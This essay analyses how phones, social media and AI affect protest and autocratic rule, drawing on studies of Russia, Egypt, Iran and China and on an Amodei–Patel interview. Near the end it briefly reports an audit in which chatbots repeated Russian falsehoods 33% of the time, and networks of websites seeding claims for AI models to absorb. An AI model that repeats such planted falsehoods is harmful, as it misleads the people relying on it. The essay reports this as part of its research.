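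A study of Russia found that social media increased protest almost entirely by helping people coordinate. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, examined whether VK, the country's main social network, made protests more likely after the fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011. Of the 625 cities in their data, 133 had a protest on the first weekend. Pavel Durov had founded VK while a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore adopted VK earlier, for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

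A city with 10% more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest, and its protests drew 19% more people. Below a certain number of users, VK had no effect. In a 2023 summary, Enikolopov and colleagues report that the results held after they corrected errors in two control variables.

Activists set up VK groups for almost every city that had a protest and used them to share practical details. Protests were smaller in cities where people were split between VK and Facebook, as one would expect if protesters needed a common place to make plans. VK didn't turn its users against the government, though. If anything, cities with more users gave the ruling side more votes.

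The Russian government hadn't expected these protests, and Enikolopov and colleagues caution that a government that did expect protests might censor plans for collective action. Chinese censors already do something like this. King, Pan and Roberts found that they often leave up criticism of the government but delete posts that could bring people together on the street. In Russia, Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and by 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to owners close to the Kremlin.

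*From the web to the streets* (2017) compared many countries and concluded that internet use made protest more common in autocracies but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely.

### Do more connected autocracies become democracies?

None of this has produced a visible wave of democracy. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann (2015) found that autocracies with more press censorship tended to have more of their population online between 1993 and 2010. Ten more points on a 100-point censorship scale went with about 0.3 percentage points more of the population online, when the average was only about 5%. We would expect the reverse if the internet were a serious threat to autocrats, because those most afraid of free speech should have been slowest to introduce it. Rød and Weidmann think these governments expected to use the internet for surveillance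 and propaganda.

They also found no sign that wider internet access made an autocracy more or less likely to move towards democracy, but they couldn't rule out an effect. Based on their published figures, if another 10% of the population went online, the odds of a move towards democracy in the next year could plausibly be anywhere from 39% lower to 39% higher. Their data also stop in 2010, just before the Arab uprisings.

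A simpler count for 2006 to 2010 gives a similar result. Autocracies with below-average internet use made 11 moves towards democracy and none towards harsher rule. Those with above-average use made seven moves towards democracy and eight towards harsher rule, including in Russia and Iran. The less connected countries were also poorer and different in many other ways, so we can't conclude that staying offline made them freer. But if the internet spread democracy by itself, we would expect the more connected autocracies to have moved towards democracy more than the others did.

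### Egypt, 2011 to 2013

Egypt is the best-known case of a protest movement that organized online. In June 2010, police in Alexandria beat a young man, Khaled Said, to death, and photographs of his injured face spread online. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, anonymously set up a Facebook page in his memory that attracted hundreds of thousands of followers. When protesters drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011, Ghonim used the page to call for demonstrations on the 25th, a national holiday honouring the police.

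Facebook helped Egyptians learn about a grievance, see how many others shared it and agree on a date. But only about a quarter of Egyptians used the internet, so most people must have heard about the protests some other way. *Egypt's media ecology in a time of revolution* describes social media as an extension of the "grapevine" of personal contacts, working alongside satellite television.

#### Did the shutdown backfire?

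In the early hours of 28 January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off the internet and mobile phones. Until then, protesters in Cairo had mostly gathered in and around Tahrir Square. That day they appeared all over the city, and by 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police. Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown itself helped to spread the protests.

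Slee (2011) explains the model behind an early version of this argument. A few people protest whatever anyone else does, and everyone else joins once a certain share of their contacts is protesting. Suppose 100 people are all in touch with one another, ten of them will protest regardless, and the others will join only if at least 20% of their contacts do. Only about 10% of anyone's contacts are protesting, so nobody else joins. If the network is then cut so that people can talk only within ten neighbourhoods of ten, two or three neighbourhoods will usually contain, by chance, at least two committed protesters, and everybody there joins. On average, about 30 people now protest, in several places.

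In the same model, a shutdown can also help the government. If 25 of the 100 people are committed protesters, all 100 protest while the network is working. After it is cut, only about 79 do on average, because some neighbourhoods have too few committed protesters to get started. A shutdown therefore works if people could see on the network that many others were protesting, but backfires if they could see that few were.

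The protests in Cairo might have spread just as far with the phones on. The 28th was a Friday, and activists had already called for a "Friday of Anger" before the government cut the network. Midday prayers brought large numbers of people to mosques throughout the city, so marches could start in many places. Egypt does at least show that a government can cut almost all communications and still lose control of the streets within a day.

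#### The army's choice

The government then called in the army, which Hassanpour describes as "practically neutral". The police had already killed hundreds of people, but on 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. On 11 February Mubarak resigned, and a council of generals took over.

The generals had their own reasons to give up Mubarak, and they kept their position by doing so. Many did not want his son Gamal, a banker with no military career, to succeed him, and Gamal's business allies threatened the army's companies. The generals may also have doubted that conscripts would shoot at crowds of ordinary Egyptians.

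*The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2014) describes what followed as a competition between Mubarak's old elite, the military and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the 2012 presidential election. The army removed him in July 2013, after huge protests against him. The following month, security forces broke up a sit-in by his supporters at Rabaa al-Adawiya Square in Cairo and killed at least 817 people in a day, according to Human Rights Watch.

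Egyptians had more smartphones in 2013 than in 2011, and the protesters in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square were just as able to film events. But the army could protect its power in 2011 by giving protesters what they wanted, while those in 2013 wanted the army out of politics. Mubarak's fall now looks more like a change of leader than a regime collapse, since the officers at the centre of the old regime were back in charge within two and a half years.

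By 2014 the new government's interior ministry was also looking for software to monitor social networks (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). The Reuters Institute's *Media, Revolution and Politics in Egypt* (2017) takes a slightly more hopeful view, arguing that social media cannot make or sustain a revolution but leave behind networks of dissent that are much harder to destroy than before. Those networks have not so far threatened President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who led the army in 2013.

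### Iran, January 2026

Iran's rulers had lost control of the news long before the protests of last winter. At least 70% of homes had satellite dishes in 2024 despite a ban, and most news came from Persian-language outlets abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Protests and the Internet Blackout That Followed*. Many Iranians also used tools to get around blocks on social media. The Islamic Republic's survival under these conditions shows that an autocracy can withstand well-informed citizens.

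The protests began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, reports that the protests reached all 31 provinces and around 190 cities before the government cut the internet. Iranians had clearly learned that others shared their anger, and they had coordinated and turned out in large numbers.

#### The blackout

On the evening of 8 January, the Iranian authorities shut down internet and mobile connections. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a sudden, almost total loss of connectivity. Ray Takeyh, an Iran expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the aim was to stop any protest leaders from contacting one another, so that individual marches would fade. He added that Iran had used shutdowns sparingly because they damage the economy, which is a small version of the dictator's dilemma.

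At first, the blackout seems to have worked no better than Egypt's. News outlets reported that it provoked people, and that gatherings grew from 9 January. Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which was offering free access. Starlink is illegal in Iran, and the government jammed its signals and hunted for the dishes. Even without jamming, it could have reached only a small share of the population. If Iran had 100,000 terminals and ten people shared each one, about 1% of its 90 million people would have had access.

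The big difference from Egypt was what the security forces did. On 10 January the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had credible reports that the security forces had received orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint, according to Global Issues' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). More than 40 people had reportedly died by 7 January, the day before the blackout, and within days the number was in the thousands.

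#### How many people died?

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in Iran's crackdown on protests, partly because the blackout made deaths hard to check. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the United States, confirms deaths through a network of activists in Iran, and Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026) notes that its counts were accurate in earlier unrest. Iran Human Rights counts only deaths that it verified itself or through two independent sources. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) collects other people's estimates. The highest figure comes from Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad, and Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6000* (2026) reports it without confirming it.

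| Who gave the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Protesters, bystanders and security forces |
| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Verified deaths of protesters in 15 provinces |
| HRANA, February | At least 7,002 | Confirmed deaths, including 214 security personnel |
| Estimates that the UK government collected | About 12,000 to 20,000 | Mostly protesters, up to mid-January |
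| Iran International | More than 36,500 | 8 and 9 January only |

HRANA still had 11,730 cases under review in February, according to Spreading Justice's *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000*. If every case proved to be a separate death, its total would be 18,732. Some are probably duplicates or mistakes, and HRANA may never learn of other deaths. A death toll between 7,000 and 20,000 seems most likely. The government's figure is hard to believe because it is less than half the number HRANA has confirmed case by case.

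The UN mission later concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children. It also found that they had arrested wounded protesters in medical facilities, detained tens of thousands of people and committed crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). By September, Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests. Amnesty International said that month that the crackdown had the "same hallmarks" as the one in 2022, which killed hundreds of people, but was on an even wider scale (AFP, *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests*, 2026).

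The regime survived the protests, and then the war that began seven weeks after the blackout.

### Why some forces shoot

Iran's rulers came to power because the Shah's army stood aside. Its generals declared themselves neutral on 11 February 1979, and the monarchy fell the same day. The new leaders did not want to depend on an army that could do the same to them, so they built up the Revolutionary Guard, which exists to protect the Islamic Republic and selects its members partly for loyalty. The Guard also controls large businesses. Its commanders could lose their wealth, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell, so they had far less reason than Egypt's generals to let the protesters win.

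Soldiers have a coordination problem much like that of protesters. An officer may be executed for refusing an order alone but celebrated if the rest of the army refuses too. Phones could help officers coordinate, for instance by showing them videos of other units joining the crowd. They could also help the government, which can monitor officers' messages more easily than their private conversations. None of the studies of phones and protest above measured whether soldiers became more likely to disobey, although their disobedience often decides the outcome.

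Phones may affect soldiers indirectly by making crowds larger. Soldiers find it harder to shoot at half a million people than at five thousand, and a larger crowd is more likely to include their own relatives. But in Iran, the forces still fired on protests that were among the largest in the Islamic Republic's history.

### More campaigns, lower odds

Protest campaigns have become more common and less successful. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, tracks mass campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 96 nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, up from about 60 in the 2000s and more than in any earlier decade. About 65% of such campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. The New York Times reported in 2022, using Chenoweth's newer data, that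 about one in six succeeded in the early 2020s.

A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer governments fall. A third of the 96 campaigns in the 2010s is 32 victories, and if 40 to 65% of the campaigns in the 2000s succeeded, that decade had 24 to 39. So the 2010s may have had many more attempts but about the same number of victories. Chenoweth's victories also include cases in which a ruler resigned but the old elite stayed, as in Egypt.

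Smaller campaigns may be part of the explanation. At their peak, campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% in the 2010s. Chenoweth thinks that recent movements rely too much on marches, which are easy to organize online, and too little on strikes, which put more pressure on a government but take longer to prepare. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci similarly argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that before social media, only a strong organization could bring 100,000 people into a square, so rulers had good reason to worry about what that organization might do next. Now a few activists can do it in a week, so a crowd of that size gives rulers less reason to worry.

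The decline probably has other causes besides technology. Governments learned from the uprisings of the 1990s and 2000s, and some got help from Russia or China. The weakest autocracies probably also fell first, so later protesters faced tougher ones, a selection effect like the one Miller found in sanctions.

Since then, protesters have won some surprising victories. In Bangladesh in 2024, Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet, and its forces killed as many as 1,400 people by the UN's estimate. Hasina fled in August after the army chose not to fire on crowds defying a curfew. In September 2025, Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms, and the prime minister resigned five days later amid deadly protests. Young Nepalis then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead the interim government. The next month in Madagascar, an elite army unit sided with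 young protesters organizing online, and its colonel became president. Phones mattered in all three countries, but the army decided the outcome in Bangladesh and Madagascar.

China and Russia would be much harder cases. Both have large armed forces for internal security, separate from the regular army. China has the People's Armed Police, which has answered solely to the Communist Party's top military body since 2018. Putin created Russia's National Guard in 2016 and put a former bodyguard in charge of it. Neither force has faced a nationwide uprising, so outsiders can only guess whether either would fire on protesters.

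## Does AI strengthen or weaken autocratic rule?

Phones have made large protests easier to organize, but soldiers and police have usually decided how those protests ended. Police can use AI to find organizers before a protest begins, and rulers may one day use machines in place of people who could refuse to shoot. Citizens can use AI too, and some people hope it will protect them in ways that social media did not.

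### Stopping protests before they start

Most research on repression examines how governments respond once people are protesting. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) studies preventive repression, which means watching, censoring or detaining opponents before they can organize. It uses a mathematical model to analyze what happens when the same technology makes both organizing and prevention easier.

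In the simplest version of the model, a government chooses how much effort to put into prevention (r) and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organizing (p). Neither sees the other's choice. The government stops the group with probability r. If the government fails, the group overthrows it with probability p, so the government's chance of falling is (1 − r)p.

Holding power is worth 1 to each side. Prevention costs the government r²/2t and organizing costs the opposition p²/2t, where t is the level of technology. A higher t makes both cheaper. The solution has three steps:

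- The government adds prevention until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens at r = tp. It therefore prevents more when it expects more organizing.
- The opposition does the same, and stops at p = t(1 − r). It therefore organizes less when it expects more prevention.
- Both conditions hold only at r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), so the government falls with probability t/(1 + t²)².

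| Technology (t) | Government's chance of stopping the group | Opposition's effort | Government's chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.24 | 1% |

At first, better technology makes the government less secure. Its risk of falling peaks when the level of technology, t, is about 0.58, then drops as prevention improves. Above t = 1, the opposition also makes less effort because the police will probably stop it, even though organizing is easier than ever.

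Under much more general assumptions, better technology still leads to more prevention and makes prevention more likely to work. The rise and fall in the government's risk depends more on the exact formulas, and Dragu and Lupu call this pattern likely rather than certain. Nobody knows where a real country would be in the table.

If a technology helps only the opposition, the government still responds with more prevention. Again, its risk of falling rises and then declines, but the government is always worse off than before because prevention costs so much. An autocrat would therefore want to block any such technology, so Dragu and Lupu infer that a technology an autocrat could block but allows probably makes the regime safer. China's government blocks many foreign websites and apps but promotes AI enthusiastically. This is only weak evidence that it expects AI to make it more secure, because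 it also wants economic growth and a stronger army.

The model also shows a gap in the research on phones and protest. Those studies count only protests that took place, so they miss any movement that police broke up while it was still a few people in a chat group.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on AI itself comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how much something varies.)

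It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but not how much AI the police already own. They first worked out which weather tends to go with unrest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police had more AI.

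A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and its published standard error gives a plausible range of 2% to 54%.

AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had a much smaller effect, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the results don't arise simply because better-run places buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues caution that their results do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

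Repression also helped the companies. After winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, some for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. This is some evidence against the dictator's dilemma, because China's demand for control has helped pay for the technology.

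*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports similar results. It compares camera locations, identified in 8.2 million street-view images, with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone did not reliably change the number of protests in a city, though they discouraged protests within about 200 metres and may have pushed some a few streets away. Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

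So the police's ability to identify people seems to matter more than whether people feel watched. That feeling may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to it.

### More arrests, fewer public services

Surveillance can also harm people who never protest. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending more on welfare. If surveillance lets the police identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

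Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this idea on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance project that reached different counties at different times. Counties that completed the system spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods than they otherwise would have. The early phases consisted of population databases, internet monitoring and street cameras, so the findings apply more to digital surveillance in general than to modern AI.

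*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared autocracies around the world from 2001 to 2017. Its index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of practices such as monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. A one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%.

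Dragu and Lupu suggest that governments might have become less violent partly because they are better at preventing protests and so have fewer to put down. But Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings rose along with digital repression. Surveillance may reduce massacres while also helping the police decide whom to torture. In Egypt, for instance, officials used spyware to find opponents, and the police then arrested at least 33 of them.

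The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weaker. Autocracies with one more unit of digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. If that effect were real, a typical regime would last about 42 years instead of 27. But other statistical methods did not reproduce the result, and when Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, more digital repression made no detectable difference. Only 41 regimes collapsed in those years, so a meaningful protective effect could have gone undetected.

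### If surveillance works, why is dissent rising?

AI has not given China's rulers the control over dissent that many people expected, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They report that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded rising dissent even as surveillance has grown. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water, because censoring a complaint doesn't remove its cause. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread for months and ended with crowds holding up blank sheets of paper and criticizing the country's leaders.

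Dissent can rise even if surveillance works. Suppose a weak economy would have doubled the number of protests from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, but police surveillance prevented a quarter of them. The national total would still rise by 50%, to 1,500, even though a comparison of places with and without police AI would show a 25% reduction. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent.

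Recorded dissent also depends on who is recording it. If actual protests fell from 1,000 to 800 but monitors found 35% of them instead of 20%, the recorded number would rise from 200 to 280. Places with a lot of surveillance can also look calmer than they are, because police who identify protesters quickly may also get the protesters' videos taken down. That would exaggerate the effect that Beraja and colleagues found, since their data come from news reports.

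Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally don't target news of local unrest, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether police AI itself changes what reporters hear about. Internal police records would be a better test, but researchers have them for East Germany only because the regime collapsed.

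A count of protests also gives a dozen builders protesting over unpaid wages the same weight as a crowd demanding a new government. The Communist Party can tolerate thousands of local disputes as long as the protesters don't join forces. In 2022, protests spread nationally and the government dropped its lockdown policy within weeks, but it stayed in power.

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews research on censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression. Different studies have found that these measures silence people, provoke them, mobilize them or leave them indifferent, and the long-term effect on regimes remains unknown. Talgatova notes that propaganda works best in stable times and tends to fail in a crisis, when people can see for themselves that it is wrong. If surveillance also tends to fail in a crisis, studies of stable periods will overstate its reliability.

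### Rulers who believe their own data

Frightened people hide what they think, so a ruler who represses them may not know how unpopular the regime is. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, who held a referendum in 1988 on extending his rule and lost it, though he had been confident of winning.

Xu argues that digital surveillance solves this problem by revealing who the opponents are. Political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2022 Foreign Affairs article. They argued that an algorithm trained on data distorted by fear and censorship will repeat the distortions, and that an autocrat lacks the free press and elections that might correct them.

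Suppose that 40% of a population opposes the regime but three-quarters of them hide it. An algorithm that reads the population's messages finds 10% opposition. After a harsh crackdown, 50% oppose the regime but nine-tenths of them hide it, so the algorithm finds only 5%. The ruler concludes that the crackdown halved the opposition, when it actually increased it.

Both arguments may be right, because finding an organizer is a different task from judging public opinion. The police can learn a lot about one person from phone locations and payments, which are much harder to fake than opinions. Those records don't show how many people would join a revolt if it seemed likely to succeed. Xu's finding that arrests rose doesn't settle the matter, since police can arrest more people without catching the organizers.

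Rulers can reduce the problem by allowing some criticism. Chinese censors often leave up complaints about corrupt local officials, which helps the central government monitor them. But the more a ruler relies on fear, the less criticism people post.

Surveillance may also make a regime less popular. The Council on Foreign Relations has published an account of a "dictator's digital dilemma", in which leaders who want digital repression must also weigh public anger and damage to their reputation. Carrozza and colleagues think visible monitoring may erode trust in the government. But people may resent cameras less than neighbours who inform on them.

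### When machines replace soldiers and officials

Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, China would need about 21 million. Software can now do much of this surveillance, and Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after buying AI and moved more of their new recruits into desk jobs. But China still relies on people in neighbourhood committees, local government and community police stations, and they could warn a friend or ignore an order.

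An autocrat depends on soldiers, who can refuse to put down protests, as Egypt's army did in 2011. If machines could patrol streets, break up crowds and make arrests, a ruler would no longer need people who might refuse to do so.

Suppose again that a country has a 10% chance each year of a very large protest, and that the security forces would give way in 20% of cases. The regime's risk of falling is then 2% a year. If machines cut that 20% to 1%, the risk drops to 0.1%. Even if phones or personal AI then doubled the number of these protests, the risk would be only 0.2%.

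The same reasoning applies to officials and workers. Clerks and judges can leak documents, lose files or delay an order they dislike, and workers can strike. If AI did most office work and much of the other work in the economy, rulers would have less to fear from these groups. Rulers would also depend less on ordinary people's taxes, somewhat like the rulers of oil states.

Automated armies still need people to command, repair and update them. A few hundred technicians are much easier to watch and reward than a million soldiers, but each technician can do more damage. If an entire army obeys whoever holds the right codes, a plotter can take control just by stealing them. The machines might also fail or do something nobody intended. Generals who expect machines to replace them have a good reason to remove the ruler while they still can.

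An elected leader could misuse such a force too. Soldiers' willingness to refuse illegal orders helps stop a president from staying in office after losing an election, and democracies would lose that safeguard.

A norm requiring human approval for any use of force would mean that someone could still refuse. The existing talks may not produce such a norm for force used inside a country. The UN convention under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons does not apply to riots and similar internal disturbances, and the Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi concerns military decisions, so an armed police drone could fall outside both.

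### Could autocracy become permanent?

Autocracies have ended through revolts, coups, quarrels over succession, economic failure and defeat in war. Some people fear that AI could prevent all of these. Surveillance would stop revolts and expose plots, machines would replace disloyal soldiers, and AI would keep the economy running even if the population were miserable. A dying ruler could leave instructions that the machines would keep enforcing. Advanced weapons would deter foreign enemies, and if every major power became an autocracy, there might be no outsider left who wanted the regime to change.

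In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei worried that part of the world could become authoritarian or totalitarian "in a way that's very difficult to displace". He also discussed, without endorsing it, the view that democracies should remove autocracies before that happens.

Patel doubted that staying in power takes much intelligence, and imagined a North Korea whose AI was far worse than everybody else's but still good enough to keep the regime in place. If Patel is right, export controls can't prevent this, because a few chips can run a large open-weight model and facial recognition takes far less computing power.

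A very durable regime is still not a permanent one. The table assumes that the risk of collapse stays the same every year.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (average autocracy, 2001–2017) | 2% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

A regime could be permanent only if its risk of losing power, by any route, kept falling towards zero. Succession looks especially hard to solve, because rivals may disagree about what a dead ruler's instructions mean, or change them. Other countries would also have powerful AI, and a regime that misjudges its own people could misjudge an enemy and start a war it loses.

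People who expect AI to make autocracies permanent can answer that the past is a poor guide, because every earlier ruler needed human helpers. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that every other weakness would disappear. There is a stronger case that AI would make autocracies last much longer. If AI only doubled a regime's life, that would still be a serious problem for anyone waiting for the regime to collapse before its state accepts limits on AI.

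### Could everyone have an AI of their own?

Amodei also raised the more hopeful possibility that everyone in an autocracy might have their own AI model to protect them from surveillance, and that the government might be unable to stop this and stay in power. Autocracies could then "disintegrate from the inside". In a milder version, the rulers would keep power but could not stop people from using AI privately.

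Amodei presented this as something to try, not as a forecast, and conceded that the same hope for the internet and social media did not come true. The argument for trying again is that AI is a different technology and people now know more about what can go wrong.

Patel replied that the effects were very hard to predict, that the internet had helped authoritarian countries more than people expected, and that there were basic reasons to think AI might too. Amodei was encouraged that industrialization had made feudalism obsolete. Patel asked why AI could not make democracy obsolete, and Amodei agreed that it could go either way.

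They also disagreed about trade. Amodei wants to keep chips and data centres out of China but would sell it the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases. Patel pointed out that this deprives the Chinese people as well as their government. The restriction also conflicts slightly with Amodei's own hope, because a citizen's AI needs chips to run on. But a personal device needs far less computing power than a data centre, so governments could restrict data-centre chips and still allow sales of smaller ones.

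A personal AI could warn its owner about spyware, explain a censored event or help encrypt a message, but it couldn't hide the owner's face from a street camera or a phone's location from the network. The strongest evidence that AI helps autocrats concerns facial recognition, and owning a personal AI wouldn't make that less effective.

| What the hope requires | What makes it plausible | How a government could respond |
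|---|---|---|
| Chips in private hands | A consumer graphics card can run models about as good as the frontier models of a year or less earlier | Restrict imports; allow only approved devices |
| Connections | A model on a person's own device works offline, and people can copy it by hand | Cut the internet and jam satellite signals, as Iran did |
| Models the state cannot block or corrupt | Anyone with the skill can modify an open-weight model | License only censored models; spread falsehoods for models to learn |
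| People who want to use them | In Chen and Yang's experiment, interest grew once students had been encouraged | Offer a convenient censored alternative |
| Safety for the users | The police cannot arrest millions of people | Punish a few owners publicly |

Corrupted models are already a problem. Talgatova cites an audit in which leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods 33% of the time. Networks of websites with almost no human readers publish huge numbers of these claims, apparently so that AI models will absorb them.

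Lack of demand may be just as large an obstacle, as it was among the Beijing students who ignored free tools for getting around censorship. A useful AI assistant would probably attract many more people, but most might be content with a government-approved one. If that assistant passed their conversations to the police, the police could learn things that people would never have told an East German informer.

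In Dragu and Lupu's terms, an AI that only protected citizens would be the kind of technology an autocrat always wants to block. In Amodei's milder version, the ruler has to allow AI because companies and schools can't function without it. China faced a similar choice over the internet and kept both commerce and censorship. A poorer autocracy that can't build its own assistants or filter foreign ones would find it harder to do both, so Amodei's hope seems most realistic in such countries.

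### Surveillance for sale

Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries that are not yet firmly autocratic. China spent decades building its surveillance system on top of a dense network of officials and informants. Other governments can now buy large parts of such a system ready-made, often under the name "safe city". Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious use for this technology, but the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested.

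Uganda's government used facial recognition from Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, according to a news report summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The government was also considering linking the system to the tax and immigration authorities.

China is not the only country whose companies sell surveillance technology to autocracies. Frantz and colleagues write that Huawei had supplied it to more than a dozen autocracies, and that private Israeli companies had reportedly sold spying software to governments including those of Angola, Bahrain and Kazakhstan. They also found that digital repression had increased in democracies, although from a lower level.

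Sales of AI surveillance systems may matter more in a country that still has competitive elections, because its voters have more to lose. A government that can identify everyone at an opposition rally can threaten their jobs or licences before the next vote. If the government loses the election anyway, its successor inherits the cameras and the database.

There is little evidence yet on how much difference the equipment makes. Carrozza and colleagues judge that AI helps governments that are already becoming more autocratic, but they do not measure the effect. Governments planning to stay in power by any means may simply be the most eager to buy it. The Chinese results might not apply elsewhere, because police in China have large population databases and officers trained to use them. A country that buys only the cameras may gain little, since cameras alone did not reduce unrest in China.

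Buyers often need the seller for training, repairs and software updates, which could give the seller's government some influence. It could insist on limits before a sale, or end support if the police used the system against peaceful protesters. But a government that did this alone would probably lose the business to a competitor. Carrozza and colleagues want democracies and international organizations to agree on where such tools are acceptable. An agreement would have little effect on sales unless China also joined, because Chinese companies gain customers whenever others refuse to sell.

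## When a regime falls, does its state start keeping the rules?

Even an autocracy that uses AI well could fall to a war, a coup or a quarrel over succession. The state would then be easier to constrain only if the new rulers accepted limits the old ones refused, and new rulers often govern much like those they replace.

### What usually follows an autocracy

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, traced 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010. When a dictator lost power, the regime also fell only about 45% of the time. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than 25 of every 100 leadership changes led to democracy.

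Democracy is much more likely to follow a regime that leaves peacefully. Nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders gave way to democracies, against fewer than one in five of those that fell to a coup, an uprising, rebels or an invasion. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that phones or AI will help crowds overthrow a ruler. But Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between countries, and rulers may be more willing to negotiate where democracy has good prospects anyway.

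Since the Cold War, regimes that fall have been more likely to give way to democracy. From 1990 to 2010, democracy followed about two in three of the fallen regimes that had been led by a dominant party, and about half of those in which one person had controlled policy and appointments. China is ruled by a dominant party, and Russia is closer to one-person rule. Most of the countries included in these figures are much smaller and weaker than either.

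### Regime change from outside

Foreign governments have rarely managed to create a democracy by removing a ruler. Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied 70 cases from the twentieth century. These states became little more democratic than similar states without an intervention, and democracies were no better than autocracies at making them democratic, according to their policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. Interventions that replaced the leader but left the institutions alone did worst. Sponsoring elections helped mainly in countries that were already fairly rich and socially united and had some experience of representative government, such as West Germany and Japan after 1945.

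The choice of cases may make intervention look slightly worse than it is. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that the dataset includes only interventions that removed a leader by force. It leaves out peacekeeping missions and American pressure on allies such as El Salvador, some of which ended in democracy. But it also leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, and Peceny thinks the omissions could cancel out.

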